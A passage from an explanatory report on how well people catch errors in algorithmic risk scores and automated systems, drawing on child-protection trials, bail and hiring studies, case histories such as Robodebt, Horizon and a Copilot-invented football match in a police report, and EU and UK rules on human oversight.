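Some notes record emotional evidence. One team that had heard concerns about a child being thrown down the stairs also noted "No fear of going home", and it sent an informal visitor instead of an investigator. The agency's written guide lists a child's fear and a caregiver's lack of attachment among the signs to consider. But the workers had not met the child. They relied on someone else's observation, which could have missed fear that was there, and treated it as one more fact in the report. Grimon and Mills did not count such remarks or test whether they led to better decisions.

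The score may also have corrected a human bias. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the score investigated Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other children, and this gap almost disappeared when teams had the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

The February 2026 version of the paper also corrects earlier drafts, one of which had reported that the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. The effect disappeared when Grimon and Mills removed 544 children whose cases had gone to an overflow meeting where nobody looked at the scores.

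### Would the score have done better alone?

No group of families in the trial had their cases decided by the score alone. State law requires the agency to investigate some allegations whatever the family's history, and it doesn't allow an investigation without a suitable allegation. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They started from the real decisions and outcomes in the group without scores:

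1. Where the team's decision matched the score rule, they kept the child's real outcome.
2. Where only the team chose to investigate, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This favours the score.
3. Where only the score rule called for an investigation, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the harm the child later suffered. They repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

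Children did better under teams that had the score than under the score rule, unless the assumed benefit of an investigation was larger than one standard deviation. One standard deviation is about twice the difference in harm between children the agency placed in foster care and those it did not. But the teams' advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

Grimon and Mills conclude that people using the algorithm's score did better than either people or the algorithm alone. The trial tested only the first comparison, between people with and without the score. The comparison with the score alone comes from a simulation, and its result is statistically uncertain. The second step of the simulation favours the score, but in other respects the comparison favours people. The model was built to predict foster care, but Grimon and Mills judged it on hospital visits. The agency had also chosen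 to limit the model's inputs, so it could not use the allegation that the workers had just heard. A current language model could process the caller's account as well as the family's history, and it might be much harder to beat.

A second estimate bears on whether the agency should have required teams to investigate children with the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the score, and only about 0.1 above when they could. Teams that could see the score had apparently already found most of the children whom a compulsory rule would have caught. This result is also tentative (p = 0.07).

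People followed the score more closely in a second trial. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) gave supervisors in Northampton County a score alongside the usual records, in an experiment with 4,752 child referrals. Supervisors with the score arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Their cases had fewer later reports of maltreatment. The two trials are fairly strong evidence for giving child protection workers a score, but weaker evidence for letting workers reject it, because neither trial had a group in which decisions were based on the score alone.

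### When the displayed score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, provided a more direct test of whether people reject wrong outputs. Hotline workers there use a similar score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, the system wrongly set some of the model's inputs to zero, so the displayed score was sometimes too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions.

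When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. Very high scores came with a label that made investigation the default, which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of cases with this label, and 57% of those that had it by mistake. Below the highest scores, there was little sign that workers corrected scores that were too high.

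These workers did much better than the people in the heart-sound experiment, who often gave up right answers to agree with a failing AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this was because the workers still had the correct records in a separate system and had learned the job before the score existed. Neither reason involves emotion. Workers who start after a tool arrives may be less able to catch its errors, much as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

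The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the score. Someone who decided mainly from the call and the records, and gave the score little weight, would produce much the same pattern. They did not ignore the score completely, though. Before the county introduced the score, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the label, and afterwards 71%.

A "correct" score is also only what the model should have produced, and it may still be wrong about the child. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among the cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15 that workers investigated, more than half of those with wrongly low scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that many investigations were worthwhile. However, some recalculated scores may include facts that emerged only after the call, such as a different adult turning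 out to be the suspected abuser. This could make the workers look more perceptive than they were, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think these later facts mattered less than the fault itself.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of Maryland courts, where human errors had produced some wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones. The hotline workers, by contrast, were better at catching scores that were too low. People may be quickest to catch the kind of mistake they most fear making, which for a hotline worker is leaving a child in danger.

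### What hotline workers knew that the score did not

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny agency. The workers described facts that the score left out or handled badly. In one case, the score seemed to be high because of a father's record, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described a visiting relative who might be dangerous. One screener disregarded a parent's criminal record because it was more than ten years old and the parent had since "started a new life".

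These are clear examples of contextual judgement, and most of them need no emotional skill. The one most likely to involve emotional intelligence is what workers called a retaliation report. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. Some screeners concluded from their phone conversations that a caller was motivated by the dispute and that the child was not in danger. Judging motives this way takes some understanding of other people, but a long list of reports by two parents about each other would suggest the same conclusion to any reader. An angry parent may also be telling the truth.

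The workers were less well informed about the tool itself. Managers had told them little about how it worked, partly to stop them from adjusting the inputs to get the score they wanted. Some workers therefore guessed, for example, that the score rose with the number of people named in a report. Additional parents and alleged abusers did raise it, but additional children lowered it. A worker who thought that having many children had raised a family's score would be correcting an error that the model did not make.

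Many of the workers also saw their job as making sure that children were safe now, whereas the score predicts events over two years. Some workers felt managers were watching how often they overrode the highest scores, and said they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement.

Interviews can show what workers considered, but not whether their overrides were right, so the same research group tried to measure that with the agency's records. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated their earlier analysis with corrected data, comparing the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child whose score was in the high-risk range.

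| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score rule alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The racial gap in the decisions of workers using the tool was much smaller than the gap from following the score alone, but almost the same as before the tool arrived. Workers seem to have kept their old pattern rather than adopted the larger gap in the scores. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were better. The score alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers in the original data, but the workers were 2 points more accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is better.

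Their original paper does include one almost perfect broken-leg cue. A report about a teenager had the highest possible score, 20, but a screener wanted to close it without an investigation because the boy was already in custody and a visit to his family would have achieved nothing.

### Judges who override algorithms

Overrides are harder to evaluate in bail decisions, where a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. Records show whether a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again, but nobody can know what a detained defendant would have done. A judge who detains a harmless defendant against an algorithm's advice therefore leaves no evidence of the mistake. Researchers can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that the algorithm did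 not take into account.

The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang got around this in a 2023 working paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The courts they studied assigned defendants to bail judges more or less at random. Lenient judges released many people whom stricter judges would have detained, so the lenient judges' cases show how such people tend to behave. The researchers used these cases to estimate how often defendants at each level of risk would offend or miss court if released. They could then compare each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved.

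When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. This is good evidence against the idea that experienced people usually know when to depart from an algorithm. The finding depends on some extrapolation, because even the most lenient judge detains some defendants.

Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the successful judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm did not have, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. Their use of extra information supports the case for contextual judgement and, like the test Alur and colleagues applied to emergency doctors, shows that some experts know something useful. Avoiding overreaction may involve managing one's emotions, since a judge who has just read about a murder by someone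 released on bail might otherwise detain defendants in the next few unrelated cases out of fear. But nobody measured the judges' emotional intelligence, and a judge could avoid overreacting simply by knowing the statistics.

Overrides can also treat people unequally. In 2011, Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges override it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. Judges in whiter counties also followed the new policy more closely, which widened the racial gap across the state. Because Albright compared defendants in the same risk category, the analysis did not require knowing what detained defendants would have done if released. Judges might have had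 other information about some defendants, but that information would have to differ by race to explain the pattern.

In later work by Albright, judges became more lenient in borderline cases when they received a lenient recommendation, possibly because they could point to the algorithm if the defendant went on to commit a crime. Some overrides may therefore reflect a judge's fear of blame more than any insight into the defendant.

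Virginia courts gave judges risk scores to help with sentencing. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend.

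This leniency is a mistake if judged only by predictive accuracy, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be unjust. Stevenson and Doleac point out that earlier researchers may have overestimated how often judges make errors of prediction, because some apparent errors were choices of this kind. For the same reason, this leniency would be poor evidence that judges had caught an error in the score.

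### Managers who override hiring tests

Employers face a similar gap in their records, since they never learn how the applicants they reject would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted people into green, yellow and red groups, from most to least promising. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. The researchers measured success by how long people stayed in the job.

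The researchers dealt with the missing outcomes partly by comparing managers instead of individual applicants. Among managers choosing from similar applicants, those who made more exceptions ended up with staff who left sooner. If managers made exceptions because they knew something useful, the opposite should have happened. The researchers also found that green applicants whom a manager had first passed over and later hired stayed longer than the yellow applicants whom the manager had preferred.

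The result suggests that many of the managers' impressions were wrong or irrelevant, at least for predicting who would stay, even though hiring should be a good setting for emotional intelligence. Employers often say they want qualities that only a person can sense. Length of stay is a narrow measure, however, and a manager might reasonably choose someone who would leave sooner but be kinder to customers. The records did not include managers' reasons, so a manager who sensed an applicant's anxiety would look the same as one who preferred people from the same school. The jobs were also fairly routine, and a test may be less useful for choosing a nurse or a head teacher.

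### Judges' moods

A person's feelings can also come from something unrelated to the case. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (2018), Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan examined juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. Unexpected wins had no effect. The increase came from judges who had studied at the university, and it fell mainly on Black defendants.

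The link with the judges' own university makes disappointment a believable explanation, since a statewide change after a defeat should have affected other judges' sentences too. But a strong team rarely loses games it is expected to win, so the result depends on a small number of weekends. The data include no measure of the judges' moods or of their awareness of them.

Later researchers have challenged some similar findings. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole boards granted far fewer requests just before a meal break than just after one. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who usually fare worse, tended to come last before a break. Another study reported that American immigration judges granted fewer applications on hot days. The legal scholar Holger Spamann corrected errors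 in the data, added many more cases and found no effect.

We therefore can't confidently claim that judges' moods regularly decide cases. Eren and Mocan's result is still a serious reason for caution about using human emotional judgement to check AI errors, because disappointment about a football match seems to have lengthened real sentences. No one has tested whether judges who are better at understanding emotions are less affected.

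### Why the results differ

The child protection trials and the bail study conflict partly because they make different comparisons. Grimon and Mills compared people who had a score with people who did not, while Angelova and colleagues compared people's overrides with the algorithm's own recommendations. Both results can be true, and together they would match the average result of the laboratory experiments. The settings also differ in what people knew and in which outcomes stayed hidden.

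| Setting | What people had that the program lacked | What nobody could observe | How researchers dealt with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado teams | The new allegation | What would have happened to a child after a different decision | Random access to the score, and hospital records for children with or without an investigation |
| Allegheny hotline workers | Details from the call, and correct records during the fault | Whether families whom nobody investigated needed help | Comparison of the displayed scores with corrected ones |
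| Bail judges | Further details about the defendant and the case | What detained defendants would have done if released | Evidence from more lenient judges with similar cases |
| Hiring managers | Personal impressions of applicants | How long rejected applicants would have stayed | Comparison of managers with similar applicants, and of applicants hired later |

Extra information can't be the whole explanation, because people had some in every setting. The Colorado workers may have used theirs better because they knew exactly what the score left out. Every report came with a new allegation, and the whole team knew the model had not used it. A bail judge, by contrast, has to guess whether the score already includes a detail, and may count it twice.

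Group discussion could also have helped. A Colorado worker with a strong feeling about a family had to persuade several colleagues, who could question it, while a bail judge usually decides alone. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams had somewhat fairer results on some measures, but the researchers could not show that larger teams protected children better, and team sizes were not randomly assigned. The Colorado teams also averaged about 20 minutes per report. Many bail hearings last only a few minutes, which leaves little time to check an uneasy feeling against the facts.

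Feedback probably explains less, since it was poor almost everywhere. The Colorado teams did not see children's medical histories. Bail judges learn of their mistakes only when they release someone who then offends, which could teach them to be too cautious. Hiring managers can observe only the people they hire.

None of these studies separates the effect of emotional sensitivity from the effect of information. Grimon and Mills randomised access to a score and left the workers' skills as they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a fault that altered the score but not what workers could sense. The bail and hiring researchers inferred from outcomes that decision-makers had private information, but did not find out where it came from. A trial at a hotline could separate the two effects by having some workers listen to a recorded call while others read an exact transcript, with the same score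 and records. If the listeners rejected more wrong scores without rejecting more right ones, they must have learned something from the caller's tone of voice that was not in the words.

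## Case reports: machine errors that people stopped or failed to stop

Records from child protection, courts and hiring show which decisions people changed, but seldom what made them suspicious. Interviews and public inquiries sometimes reveal this, because witnesses describe what they noticed, whom they told and what happened next. Five well-documented cases date from 1983 to 2025, and only the latest involved a language model. The others involved a satellite warning system, two programs for recovering benefits, and accounting software. These four are poor evidence of the kinds of mistake modern AI makes, but better evidence of what organisations do when someone finds a mistake.

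### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. An attack seemed plausible. A Soviet jet had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and according to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), hardliners in the Kremlin increasingly believed that an American strike was coming.

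Petrov correctly decided that the alarm was false. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket launches.

Petrov gave reasons for his judgement besides the intuition that the popular version of the story credits. He told the Washington Post, in an interview that the National Security Archive quotes, "I had a funny feeling in my gut", but he also said: "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." His training had led him to expect an all-out assault, and he didn't completely trust the system because it was fairly new, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017). He also told the Post that ground radars had shown no sign of an attack.

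The number of missiles was the best of these reasons. A real attacker would want to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, which five missiles could not do, whereas a faulty sensor might report any number. The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence at first, because ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, minutes after a satellite would detect the launch. It became stronger as time passed. But the satellite system reported the launches "with the highest degree of certainty", as Petrov put it in a 2015 interview quoted in All That's Interesting's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who ‘Saved The World’*.

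Petrov's gut feeling may have been what this inference felt like before he had put it into words. He may also have had the feeling first and worked out the reasons afterwards, since he gave these interviews many years later. Either way, the feeling was about how implausible the attack seemed and did not depend on reading anyone's emotions. Emotional intelligence more likely helped him stay calm enough to think. He recalled 15 seconds of shock, and another officer shouting at him to remain calm and do his job while he juggled phones and consoles.

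People have caught similar errors without any reported gut feeling. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

Petrov also had less power than the legend suggests. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) reports that the system had already sent an automatic alert to the general staff. Accounts differ on whether he withheld his own report or reported a malfunction, but he could only advise his superiors. In 2006, the Russian government said that nobody could have ordered a nuclear strike on the evidence of a single system. The government had an obvious interest in saying so, but we can't know whether the Soviet leadership would have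 launched missiles if Petrov had confirmed the warning.

The case also does not show that Petrov could tell true alarms from false ones. No American attack came, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would have had a perfect record. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log. The public learned about the incident only in the 1990s, when a retired Soviet general described it. Other officers may have caught errors that nobody described.

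### Robodebt

Unlike Petrov, who had to judge a single alarm, staff in Australia's welfare offices faced a faulty rule that kept producing wrong results. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a scheme known as Robodebt to reclaim benefits it believed it had overpaid. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the Department of Human Services estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income, taken from tax records, by 26. If the estimate was higher than the income the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

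Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is $26,000, so the program estimates $1,000 for every fortnight, and she appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by the expert who analysed the method for the government's inquiry, points out that averaging suits only people with stable earnings, which many people on benefits do not have.

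The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. When the records differed, compliance officers examined only the most suspicious cases, about 20,000 a year, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). Robodebt removed most of that review and left recipients to prove that they did not owe the money. About 526,000 people received debt notices.

Staff noticed the problem early. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that in 2014, before the scheme began, an assistant director, Tenille Collins, had reservations about the lack of testing. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions until 2017, found the debts "bizarre or magical" because he was used to receiving an explanation of each debt from the team that had raised it, and these debts came without one. Like the Allegheny hotline workers who did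 not follow faulty scores, he had learned the job before the software changed it.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to the head of the department in 2017 to warn that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. The Canberra Times reports that nobody acted on the warning and that she retired that July. Managers told employees who raised concerns "over and over" that the system was working as intended, according to Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*.

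An advocacy service told a parliamentary inquiry about a disability pensioner with a brain injury whose case showed that employees could not override the automated process (barnoldlaw, 2022). Tribunal members could set aside the debts that came before them, and several ruled against income averaging, but their rulings did not help other people whose debts came from the same calculation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite these decisions.

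The government stopped relying solely on averaged income in November 2019, as a court challenge succeeded. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled all the debts based on averaging. By then, some people had taken out loans or used up their pension savings to pay them. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which deal with how an error gets stopped once someone notices it. The Commission wanted the agency to consult frontline staff when designing a program and to respond to their feedback afterwards. It also called for a system to bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and for senior staff to spend time serving the public themselves. Finally, it recommended removing any feature that let a warning about a person's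 vulnerability expire automatically. These warnings matter for contextual judgement because an employee can't make allowances for a brain injury that the record no longer mentions.

A separate public service investigation found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times. SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* says that one of former department head Kathryn Campbell's breaches was creating a culture that prevented people from properly raising problems. For Robodebt, then, premise 3 held for at least some employees, who could tell that their judgement was better than the program's, but premise 4 failed because the workplace did not let them correct the program.

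### Michigan's fraud system with and without staff

Michigan made a similar mistake with averages. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. The state laid off many of the agency's staff. Government Technology reports that until August 2015, the system could issue fraud accusations without any human check. The penalty was 400% of the amount involved, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

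The state later reviewed the accusations, and the results allow a rough comparison between the computer alone and the computer with staff. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives the first result for the computer alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives figures for cases with some staff involvement, from about halfway through the agency's review of those cases. A document held by the Maryland General Assembly gives a different count for the computer alone, and in 2018 the journalist Robert Charette published the corresponding figure for cases involving staff.

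| | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, 2016 review | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, alternative count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, alternative count | 22,589 | 44% |

Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those that did not, on either count. This difference may not mean that people caught many of the errors, because the state did not randomly assign cases to staff, and "some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a brief look.

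The accusations that staff handled were probably sounder from the start than the computer's, so the true benefit of staff involvement is unknown. Suppose staff had received the same mix as the computer, with 93 wrong accusations in every 100, and never cleared a guilty person. To end up with findings that were 47.5% wrong, they would have had to reject about 87 of the 93. Only about 13 accusations in every 100 would then have become findings, so staff would have needed to examine about 210,000 accusations to produce the 28,000 findings in their group. An agency short of staff is unlikely to have examined that many.

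The errors that staff left in place are easier to explain. In 72% of the findings that the state reversed, the agency had averaged quarterly wages. Averaging made someone who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter and then claimed unemployment benefit appear to have earned wages throughout. An employee who started from the same averages would probably make the same mistake as the computer, however carefully they checked the rest of the file. Shared errors like this limit what any reviewer can add. The remedy was to get weekly wage records, which doesn't require empathy or intuition.

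Unemployment lawyers and advocates outside the agency noticed the pattern when appeals surged and they found case after case in which the accusation was unfounded. The fund that received most of the fines grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The agency therefore had little financial reason to ask why fraud findings had suddenly increased. In 2015 it began requiring staff to review every fraud finding, and the state later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. By then the claimants had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

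### Horizon and the people it accused

In the British Post Office scandal, the people best placed to notice the errors were accused of causing them. From 1999, sub-postmasters, who run local branches under contract, had to use Fujitsu's accounting software Horizon, which sometimes reported shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters repay these shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports around 1,000 wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015, while the BBC says that more than 900 people faced false accusations.

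Sub-postmasters had contextual knowledge that the Horizon software lacked, including what they had sold, what was in the till and whether they had taken any money. But they could not inspect Horizon's internal records, so they could rarely prove that the software was at fault. Many reported shortfalls they could not explain, and the Post Office treated these reports as evidence of carelessness or theft.

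Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He found that senior and junior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors (quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer, *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*). This goes beyond automation bias, because the Post Office continued to maintain that the system was accurate even though some of its people had reason to doubt it.

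The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) calls the effect on victims "disastrous". At least 59 people contemplated suicide, and Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what had happened to them. He also criticised the Post Office and the government for an unnecessarily adversarial attitude to compensation, which they kept even after accepting that the software was wrong. The Post Office (2025) has since apologised, and its chair, Nigel Railton, admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters".

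More emotional sensitivity might have made the investigators kinder but not necessarily more accurate. An investigator good at reading faces would have seen that a sub-postmaster was frightened, but a thief facing prison would be frightened too. The number of complaints was more informative. Hundreds of people who did not know one another reported the same kind of unexplained loss after they began using the same software, but any one investigator would have seen only a few of these reports.

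A later volume of the inquiry's report is due to cover how the Post Office came to prosecute so many innocent people. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gives September 2026 as the earliest expected date. The police are waiting for that volume before they recommend any criminal charges, so it is not yet clear who at the Post Office knew enough to stop the prosecutions.

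### An invented football match in a police report

A recent British case shows how a language model's mistake can get past several human reviewers. In November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. On 16 October, a panel that advises the city council on safety at sports grounds decided that visiting fans should not attend. It relied heavily on advice from West Midlands Police, who described serious disorder involving Maccabi fans in Amsterdam a year earlier.

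The panel met again on 24 October to reconsider the risks, with a written police report. The report gave Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as one against the London club West Ham United on 9 November 2023. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built on a language model, had invented this match when a police employee used it to search for information. West Ham actually played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening. A keen football fan might have remembered this, and anyone could have looked it up in a minute.

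Nobody in the force did so before the report reached the panel, though a senior officer had compiled it and the force's most senior level had approved it. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces, found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit and that the unit's commander for the match took no part in preparing the report. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) concludes that the force did not properly validate the material and that confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) affected its advice.

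Other errors in the report fitted the belief that Maccabi fans were unusually dangerous. The report described them throwing members of the public into a river, but Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi fan had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by pro-Palestinian demonstrators. Reviewers are unlikely to feel uneasy about a false statement, or a biased hiring score, that agrees with what they already think.

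People outside the force exposed the problems. The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about the report and published their objections on 23 November. Members of Parliament then questioned the chief constable, Craig Guildford, who attributed the imaginary match first to "social media scraping" and later to a Google search. He told them in January that the force did not use AI, but wrote six days later to say that the match had come from Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that nobody had told him this before he gave evidence, but criticises his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

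Copilot did not cause the ban by itself. The invented match first appeared in the report of 24 October, eight days after the original decision. However, the committee says that some of the doubtful claims in a police letter sent on 10 October came from an AI search, so AI may have influenced the decision in other ways. The report would have been misleading even without Copilot's material, because people added errors of their own. It said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, a figure that Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch police said they had deployed 1,200.

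A representative of the Community Security Trust, a charity that protects British Jews, warned that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community. The police recorded this warning but recommended the ban before consulting local Jewish representatives. The committee thinks earlier consultation would have introduced different views of the Maccabi fans. Taking the community's feelings seriously might therefore have helped indirectly, by bringing in people more likely to question the evidence.

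The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination* reports that Guildford has since retired and that his successor paused the use of Copilot. In August 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. One allegation is that the staff member obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone should face disciplinary proceedings.

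### Why noticing was not enough

| Case | Who noticed the error | What made them notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile warning | Duty officer | Too few missiles, a new system and a gut feeling | Advise superiors |
| Robodebt | Welfare staff and tribunal members | Debts with no explanation, and a calculation that ignored when people had worked | Warn managers, or cancel single debts |
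| MiDAS | Claimants and lawyers | Unfounded accusations and a surge in appeals | Appeal one case at a time |
| Horizon | Sub-postmasters | Losses that they could not explain | Complain, at the risk of prosecution |
| Police report | Journalists, Dutch police and Members of Parliament | Conflict with public records and witnesses | Publish and ask questions |

Petrov is the only one of these people known for acting on a gut feeling, and he also had good reasons. The rest mostly relied on facts or on comparisons with how things used to work. Emotion may have mattered more after they found the error. Taylor's anger on behalf of vulnerable people may have helped her keep protesting, while some of the anonymous employees in the Robodebt report felt silenced and left. People who care more about the victims may persist longer, but no inquiry tested this.

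Robodebt and MiDAS also show a weakness in checking one case at a time. If the rule is wrong, a reviewer can correct a hundred outputs and the system will keep producing more errors, so someone must be able to stop the rule. A small random check can sometimes reveal the problem before many people complain. If 93% of Michigan's automated fraud findings were wrong, an official who checked 20 of them at random would probably have found 18 or 19 errors.

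These cases show that some of the warnings officials ignored were right, but not what share of warnings are right or how many a manager should act on. After a disaster, investigators search thousands of documents for signs that someone knew, and they usually find some. Staff presumably also warn about programs that turn out to work well, but nobody holds an inquiry into those programs.

The errors that become public are also mostly false accusations, because people who lose money or go to prison have a strong reason to complain, while someone whom a program wrongly clears of fraud does not. Wrongful overrides are even harder to find. If a nurse dismisses a correct alert and the patient dies, the death may look like the natural course of the illness. If the nurse instead corrects a wrong alert, there is nothing to investigate. To learn how often people catch errors or create them, a hospital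 would have to record every override at the time, track what happened to the patient, and check a random sample of the outputs that nobody questioned.

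## What the law asks of human reviewers and what workplaces allow

The employees who questioned Robodebt had no power to stop it. European law is meant to give some reviewers similar power, but its most detailed duties do not apply yet. Those duties also let employers decide how much time a reviewer gets for each case.

### What the rules require

The most specific duties are in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. If the system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm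 a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 mentions automation bias but requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. This is a weak requirement, since Vicente and Matute's uninformed students knew roughly how often the AI erred and still followed its wrong advice. The article does not mention the opposite fault, disuse, although most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm would have done better to follow it. The article also places the design duties on the provider, who can add a stop button but can't decide how many cases a nurse reviews in an hour.

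Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Having a bank clerk make the final decision therefore doesn't take the process outside Article 22 if the clerk nearly always follows the score.

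The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and it lets ministers declare which kinds of involvement count. Organisations may now make many more significant decisions by computer alone, as long as they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

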